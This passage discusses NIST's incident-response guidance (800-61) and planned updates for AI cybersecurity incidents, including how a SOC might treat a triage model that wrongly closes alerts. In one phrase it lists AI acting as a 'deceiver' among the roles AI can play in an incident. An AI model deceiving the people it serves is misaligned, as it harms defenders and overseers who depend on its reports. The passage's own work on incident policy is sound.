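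Guidance specific to AI is still in preparation. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) discusses changes to the incident guidance and describes roles AI can play in an incident, such as target or deceiver. In planning slides, NIST proposes two lines of work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One would update incident response for attacks on AI systems, and the other would cover misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety.

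A triage model that wrongly closes an alert fits the second category better, since the slides list operational failures in high-stakes settings as a kind of malfunction. It is unclear whether a missed intrusion at an ordinary company would be serious enough to count. Until NIST settles the scope, a SOC will have to set its own limit on missed attacks and schedule for checking closed alerts.
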